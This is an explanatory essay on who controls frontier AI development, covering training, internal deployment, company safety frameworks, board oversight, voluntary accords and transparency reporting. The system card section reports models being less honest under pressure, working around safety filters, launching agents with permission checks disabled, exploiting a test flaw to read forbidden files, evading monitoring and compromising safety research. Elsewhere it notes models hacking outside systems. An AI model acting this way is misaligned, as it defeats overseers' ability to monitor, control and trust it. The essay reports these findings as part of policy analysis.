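# Who controls AI development when private companies lead it: transparency, code audits and the limits of regulation

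## Who decides how advanced AI is built?

A few private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They train general-purpose models that can write, program, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer, and they sell access to these models or use them in their own products. Researchers call models at or near the highest capability of their time frontier models, and the companies that train them frontier developers. Some laws instead define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

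Executives at the companies that build advanced AI make most of the decisions about it. Governments have begun to pass laws, and the companies publish promises and test results, but no outside body routinely approves a frontier model before a company trains it. Outsiders' potential influence depends partly on law and partly on how the technology is made, because some steps leave far more for them to examine than others.

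### How a model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them or more. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

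Training needs data, code and computing power. The data are trillions of tokens of text and software, which the company gathers from the web, licenses from publishers or generates with earlier models. The training code is a human-readable program that prepares the data and adjusts the weights. It runs each passage through the model and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability was 10%, the error is about 2.3; at 50% it is about 0.7. The program then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly in that direction.

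The computing bill follows from the arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data would therefore need about 6 × 10^25 operations. With 20,000 specialised chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would last about three months. (These are round numbers for illustration. Many current models use only part of their weights for each token, which makes them cheaper.)

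After this first stage, the model can continue almost any text, and it will continue instructions for making a poison as readily as a poem. Further training, called post-training, turns it into a product. Staff give it example conversations to imitate. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person, another model or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of what users experience as a model's character, including what it refuses to do, comes from this stage. The company decides what behaviour to aim for when it chooses the examples and the scoring, but training does not always produce that behaviour.

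Engineers then add safeguards around the finished weights. At Anthropic these include classifiers (separate models that screen conversations for dangerous requests), access controls, and rewards for people who find ways around the protections. None of this changes the weights, and anyone who can run the model directly can omit the safeguards.

### Use inside the company

A company can run a model as soon as the weights exist. Selling it to the public takes longer, because the company has to test for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and find enough chips to serve customers. In the meantime its own staff can use the model, which is called internal deployment. The company may keep the model in-house for months or never release it.

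One of the most valuable internal uses of a model is building the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that its AI agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Code volume is a crude measure of progress, and the figure is the company's own. But Anthropic has since told investors that it expects its models to be able to accelerate AI development "dramatically" before long, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026). Deutscher also reports that the company is considering whether people should have to approve certain research tasks that its models now do automatically.

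Few choices a developer makes are more consequential than whether a human signs off on the work of an AI that is helping to build its successor. Anthropic was still deciding this in private, though the practice was already under way. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ*, quoted another admission from the same filing, that the company had in the past failed to notice significant accelerations in its own development until after they had happened. Outsiders will probably notice such accelerations even later than the company does.

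An internal model has no customers to complain about it, and it need not come with a system card, the report on tests and risks that a company usually publishes at release. Staff may also use it through tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires the company to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose certain risks "that significantly exceed" those of every model it has already analysed. These risks are sabotage by the AI itself and the automation of research. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination about its own model, and a model that is only somewhat riskier than those already analysed does not trigger the requirement.

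### The decisions, and who takes them

The company developing a model first decides how large it will be, what data to train it on, and what it should be good at. These choices commit money many months ahead and largely determine which dangers the model could pose. The company next chooses which tests to run and what result would count as alarming, and then which safeguards to use. It also decides when its staff may start using the model, when to release it, and to whom. Finally, it decides whether to publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

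At Anthropic, internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. After approving the report, they tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of the board.

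The one exception is when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, the argument that other developers' models already impose much of the danger, so one more adds little. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can delay a release until it is satisfied about safety. The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach, alongside a newer document about its legal duties. On paper, OpenAI's directors have a clearer power to delay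 an ordinary release than Anthropic's directors have under the scaling policy, though each company keeps that power within its own structure.

Google, Meta and xAI also publish safety frameworks, but ownership is a better guide to who has the final say at these companies. Google's AI laboratory belongs to Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk runs xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Research heads and product managers no doubt settle most lower-level questions, including daily ones about data and tests, but they do so as employees.

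### Why private companies lead

University researchers developed many of the methods behind today's models, and for decades a good laboratory could test its ideas on its own equipment. Developing frontier models now costs too much for that. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to its filing with the US securities regulator (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, has about $9 billion a year for all the fields it supports.

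Computing made up more than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months of the year, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The company has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure by 2045, half of it before the end of 2030. Google and the chip designer Broadcom account for nearly a third of the total, and they agreed in April to supply several gigawatts of computing power; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX each have deals worth more than $100 billion. A professor with a three-year grant cannot afford contracts of this size. Deutscher adds that Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it and pays a premium for anything sooner.

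A large state could afford to lead. The whole $895.4 billion is roughly what the United States spends on its military in one year, so a lack of money cannot fully explain why governments do not lead. Companies lead partly because they have found customers. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and every sale helps to pay for the next training run. Companies can also raise capital faster than most legislatures could. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its first public share sale in November, a few months after SpaceX had raised $75 billion.

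Researchers join AI companies for the pay, which includes shares, and for the chips, since anyone who wants to work on the largest models has to work where those models are built. Anthropic's programme to match employees' charitable donations, an unusual expense that indicates the sums involved, cost the company $2 billion in a single quarter. Few universities or ministries could compete with such an employer for staff.

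The same finances limit the companies' choices. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of its promised spending by the end of September 2027, slightly more than the roughly $68 billion it would receive in revenue over four quarters at the latest rate. It could survive a delayed release, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. But a long pause would be very expensive, and the executives who signed the spending contracts are the ones who would have to order it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also read the October version of the filing as a claim that the business will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. If Anthropic's management believes that, it would be least willing to give up this use of AI, which is also the most sensitive kind of internal deployment.

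Some outsiders have commercial leverage over Anthropic. It owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). A supplier of that size could in principle slow a developer down, but it would do so for its own reasons, and Google competes directly with Anthropic.

### Knowing, checking and stopping

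To control a company, outsiders must be able to find out what it is doing, check that this information is true, and change the company's course or stop it. They can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, they might learn what a company is doing from a leaked memo but have no way to check it, and a court can halt a product that its judges barely understand.

Shareholders can learn a lot about an AI company but have little power to stop it. US law requires a company to publish details of its debts, risks and plans before it sells shares to the public, so anyone thinking of buying Anthropic's shares could read hundreds of pages about them. Buyers also get votes, but according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to outvote all the other shareholders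 combined, and the trust elects most of the directors.

The public is in an even weaker position. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help to people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that it had therefore switched on stricter protections as a precaution. It also published a long system card with its test results, some of them unflattering. The release did not require the agreement of anyone outside the company, and readers learned what the company had found and why it had gone ahead only when the model was already on sale. A biologist who thought the protections too weak could then write to the company or to a newspaper.

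Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the July 2026 version gives outsiders more to read. The company's Risk Reports must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, observes that this lets Anthropic declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and carry on anyway. An outside reviewer must examine the report only in some cases, chiefly when a model is capable enough to automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The threshold for such automation is high. Either the models must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress must double for reasons that plausibly include automation.

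When a review does happen, the reviewer receives a nearly complete text within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment in public. By then the chief executive and the scaling officer have already approved the report, and the reviewer can say they were wrong but cannot overrule them. Anthropic says it does not bind itself more tightly because, if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. In the same document, it writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate, but it does not give any third party that power over its own releases.

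## Can companies be held to their own promises?

An outside reviewer can criticise Anthropic's decisions but not overrule them, so the main restraints on the company are its own policy and the directors and trustees who could step in if executives ignored it. Other frontier developers rely on similar arrangements. How well these work depends largely on who can rewrite the policy and who can dismiss the executives.

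### From threshold to response

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for it, and commits to certain protections if a model has it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with the evaluation group METR to devise such policies in 2023, describes the original aim as creating "forcing functions". Once a company has declared that training a model with a given ability is unsafe without certain protections, it has a strong reason to build them quickly.

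One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when a model could significantly help people with only a basic scientific education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Nobody can test this directly, so testers ask the model questions that usually only specialists can answer, or give novices a planning exercise with and without the model's help. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored about 25% on such an exercise, and people who also had the model scored about 63%. No score marks exactly where help becomes "significant", which partly explains why Anthropic applied precautionary protections to that model.

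The threshold for automated AI research includes a number, but applying it also takes judgement. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example. In a normal year, developers might use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Anthropic has to compare the current pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

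On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in a system card that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

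Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. At this stage, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It will also fund ambitious security research and publish its findings for outside review. It recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even hackers backed by the most capable states could not steal the weights to cause a catastrophe, and that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse the models to cause one. Anthropic does not promise to meet those recommendations alone. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong safety case, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

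On 30 November, three weeks after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up sales for safety. But a pause in general release does not necessarily stop staff from using new models to build their successors, and Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses.

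### What the companies loosened and tightened

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company promised to pause training if its protections became inadequate for its models, and to resume only once they were adequate. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between routine tests from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its stronger security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

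The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, with narrow exceptions for cases such as a reckless competitor racing ahead. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy turned much of that commitment into recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's plans for what it would do on its own were more modest, and included a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

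Anthropic sets these goals itself and decides whether it has met them. In February it set the goal of becoming, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its own weapons safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The goal was specific, and it was not an easy target, since the company said it had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for the purpose, compared the results with bounties it had run from April to September, and marked the goal as completed on 6 October.

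Some of the 2026 changes tightened the policy. At least 200 employees must receive the full text of each Risk Report, which makes it harder for executives to hide an awkward finding by redacting it. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board receives an account of those reports every quarter. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

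GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep promises it would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A promise to pause falsely reassures outsiders if the company drops it when pausing becomes expensive, but removing the promise means they can no longer quote it back to the company.

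Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. Its August *Risk Report* lists changes including new thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, and new rules on redaction and review. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison for each version, so readers can see what changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not need its consent.

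OpenAI has also revised its Preparedness Framework. Under the first version, from December 2023, the company rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower after safeguards, and it had to stop developing a model if any rating remained critical. The April 2025 version kept only the high and critical levels. OpenAI may now release a model with high capability if its leaders judge that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

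The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the tracked risks, leaving it to other company rules, and added AI self-improvement. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Both companies' safety rules now take competitors' behaviour into account, so one developer's weak safeguards can lead another to loosen its own.

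### Who can dismiss the executives

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary company answer mainly to its shareholders, but those of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the company's charter and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. This duty protects directors who turn down profit for safety, but it hardly compels them to do so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a model has no such right. Courts also defer to any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have made.

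Anthropic added the trust to give directors a reason to use that freedom. The trust holds a special class of shares whose only important right is to elect and remove directors. Under the plan Anthropic announced in 2023, the trust would elect more of the board in stages until it had chosen a majority. The trustees pick their own successors, so investors cannot replace them with friendlier ones.

The trust therefore acts indirectly. It cannot order the company to withdraw a model, but it can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive. Under the scaling policy, the trustees can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewer. They depend on Anthropic's own briefings to know when they need to use these powers.

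The 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If the listed company kept that provision and counts votes in the same way, no supermajority could form without the founders, who hold a majority of the general vote. They could then protect the trust from other investors or lead the effort to weaken it.

OpenAI began as a charity and in October 2025 reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It controls the corporation through a separate right to appoint and remove directors. The safety committee that can delay OpenAI's releases is part of the foundation.

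The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these terms before they let the reorganisation go ahead. If OpenAI strips its safety committee of its power, the two officials can try to enforce the agreement, a protection Anthropic's trust lacks. But they cannot make the committee use its power, and at the time of the reorganisation nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the corporation they were supposed to oversee.

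OpenAI's board has used its ultimate power, to dismiss the chief executive, once. On 17 November 2023, four of the charity's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were entitled to do this because they owed their duty to the charity's mission and investors had no vote.

The board's dismissal of Altman lasted five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm's review later found that the board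 had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

The directors explained themselves badly, and a board with a clear safety reason and evidence for it might have kept more of the staff. Even so, the episode is a serious warning for anyone relying on the trust or the foundation, because a board can dismiss a chief executive but cannot make engineers stay or make a supplier keep running chips for a company that has lost them. The board had also been poorly informed. Helen Toner, a director who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

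### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and publishing their systems' limitations. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

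OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of 53%. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, scored at least 60% (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon). Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure visible compliance. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets a zero, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. The commitments were also often vague, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them. The difficulty of scoring also shows that, more than two years after the first companies signed, the public could not tell whether many of the promises had been kept, because nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

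### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the next set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not sign the accord.

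The accord has four layers. First, companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company acts on them.

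Banks use a similar arrangement, but a bank's supervisor can demand the findings and punish the bank. Under the accord, the reports go only to the company's own board, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores the agreement. The accord also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor. The board committee may be weakest at companies controlled by one person. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the directors who would sit on it.

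Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start". The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by providing for outside auditors who report to a named group of directors. But it repeats their mistake of giving the public no way to learn whether any company has complied.

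Within weeks, Anthropic disclosed further incidents, and Trump's Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" for companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, saw this as a striking claim of federal authority from an administration that had just endorsed voluntary oversight.

### The arguments over self-regulation

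Companies can change their rules much faster than legislatures can change laws. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026, while its models were improving quickly. Its staff also see a model's abilities before anyone else, and they know which tests have stopped being informative. A law that fixed the details of testing in 2023 would probably require some tests that are useless now.

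Voluntary rules can also serve as a draft for law. The accord's signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense, and lawmakers would then have some experience of what works. Amodei has since proposed legislation of his own.

Amodei also argues that good practice spreads through competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. The approach works best for practices that recruits can see and that cost little. Amodei concedes that the effect is stronger for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

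The speed of self-regulation is also the main argument against it, because a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one. A company is most likely to loosen a rule when it begins to cost money, which is when outsiders most need it to hold. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Expertise does not remove this problem, because the people who know most about a model often own shares in the company that wants to sell it.

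Internal experts also have to persuade their executives. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had its framework, its Safety Advisory Group and its board committee by then.

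## What do companies' published reports reveal?

Most of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from documents the companies publish themselves, though the public learned of the warnings inside OpenAI from a newspaper. These documents include system cards, safety frameworks and regular risk reports, some of which California and European Union laws now require. A careful reader can learn a lot from the best ones, but that knowledge alone is far from enough to change a company's conduct.

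### How publication could change conduct

For published information to change what a company does, the company has to publish something true and relevant, and someone outside has to understand it. That reader, or someone the reader tells, must then be able to act. A customer can buy elsewhere, an investor can sell, a journalist can write a story and an official can open an inquiry. Finally, the company must prefer changing to putting up with the reaction. Sometimes the prospect of publication is enough, because executives who will have to publish a bad number have a reason to improve it first.

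In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford criticised the faith placed in transparency. They argued that people can look inside a system without understanding it, and that people who do understand it may have no power over its owner. A company can also publish so much that the important facts are hard to find, and a description of a system that keeps changing is soon out of date. They also objected that transparency leaves oversight to individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and act on it.

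Restaurants in Los Angeles are the best-known counterexample. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window. Inspectors had been visiting for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results. Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores, tax records and hospital admissions before and after the change in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness appeared to fall by 20%. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research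 group at Harvard.

The hospital result was a mistake. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so admissions were unusually high to begin with. They found the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out the possibility that scores improved only because inspectors had become more generous. Their study still shows that ordinary people will use information if it is simple and they see it when they are choosing where to eat, but it no longer shows that the food became safer.

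Jin and Leslie also found that restaurants improved almost as much in cities where displaying the card was optional. Economic theory predicts something like this when buyers can verify quality for free. The best seller advertises its quality, and buyers assume the silent sellers are worse. The best of the silent sellers then has a reason to advertise too, and so on down to the worst. Jin and Leslie note that the restaurants may also have expected the card to become compulsory soon. But county inspectors issued the restaurants' cards in a standard format, whereas AI companies mostly write their own reports in their own formats. Probably few people choosing a chatbot know which companies have stayed silent.

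### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose, not how safe they are. The index, now in its third edition, is the closest thing AI companies have to a hygiene grade. It has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each sufficiently specific disclosure. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and how the company releases it. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company handles incidents.

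The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by about 10 points on average.

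| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding down), partly because the four newcomers averaged only 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by about six points, from 55 to 49. Even that smaller drop is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but now it must list the abilities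 it specifically trained for. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores.

Better evidence of a decline is that companies have stopped publishing particular facts. AI21 Labs had disclosed that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI used to name Microsoft as its computing provider, but no longer names one. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it was keeping its public commitments, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) recounts. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

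Companies disclosed least about the size and make-up of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing. Ten of the 13 disclosed nothing about the environmental cost of training. No company disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score is due to the model having already seen the answers. Only four companies published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model, and only three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

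IBM earned every point for what goes into a model and was the only company to give outsiders, such as auditors, access to its training data. It said its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million, which is tiny by frontier standards, and rivals have less to gain from IBM's secrets than from OpenAI's. IBM also sells to businesses, which take on legal risks when they build a model into their products, so they have reason to ask questions. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, against 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers. The sample is small, and Amazon scored only 39 despite its business customers, but the pattern fits the idea that companies disclose more to buyers who will use the information.

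A high score does not guarantee safety. A company gets one point for publishing its terms of use and one for publishing its risk tests, though the tests matter far more. Grades can also encourage companies to aim for the grade. Leslie told Stanford GSB (2005) that health insurers "might start modifying their behavior to get the best grade" even if the criteria were poor. Still, asking companies for specific facts does seem to get some of them disclosed. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, whereas 11 of the 16 companies in the earlier study of White House commitments had published nothing on the subject. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to new disclosures that companies made for the index.

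### Reading a system card

In September 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair runs to more than 200 pages and includes many unflattering findings. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

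Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models and more willing to say things it knew to be false when told to. While staff were using the model, monitoring caught it working around safety filters and, very rarely, starting other agents with their permission checks switched off. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. The model was also unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. These findings could show officials and rival researchers which problems to look for in other models.

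Anthropic's account of how it made the model is much less detailed. It describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, other datasets and model-generated material, and names the company's web crawler, but does not give the amount of data or identify the private datasets used. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also listed the previous model's number of weights, architecture and training methods as undisclosed. That model was Claude Fable 5.

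Readers also have to trust Anthropic's measurements. It reported that incidents involving filters and permissions made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. If it monitored 100 million outputs, that could still mean almost 10,000 incidents, counting only those the monitoring caught. Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself and interpreted the results. In one test, a version of the model without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy for its models and used simulated people as targets. That objection is fair, but Anthropic chose the test, and outsiders have no better result to use instead.

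Companies sometimes base their conclusions on employees' opinions rather than tests. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. The employees may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could repeat the survey.

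The Norwegian research institute Simula compared several companies' system cards. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on private tests, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. Simula also thought that Anthropic had put bad news under reassuring headlines. The card included a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula found similar faults at OpenAI and Google, but judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compared with others and about test material leaking into training data.

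### Who notices, and what happens then

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a good test of whether published facts reach the people who could use them. The 186-page document revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low", and most news coverage led with that change.

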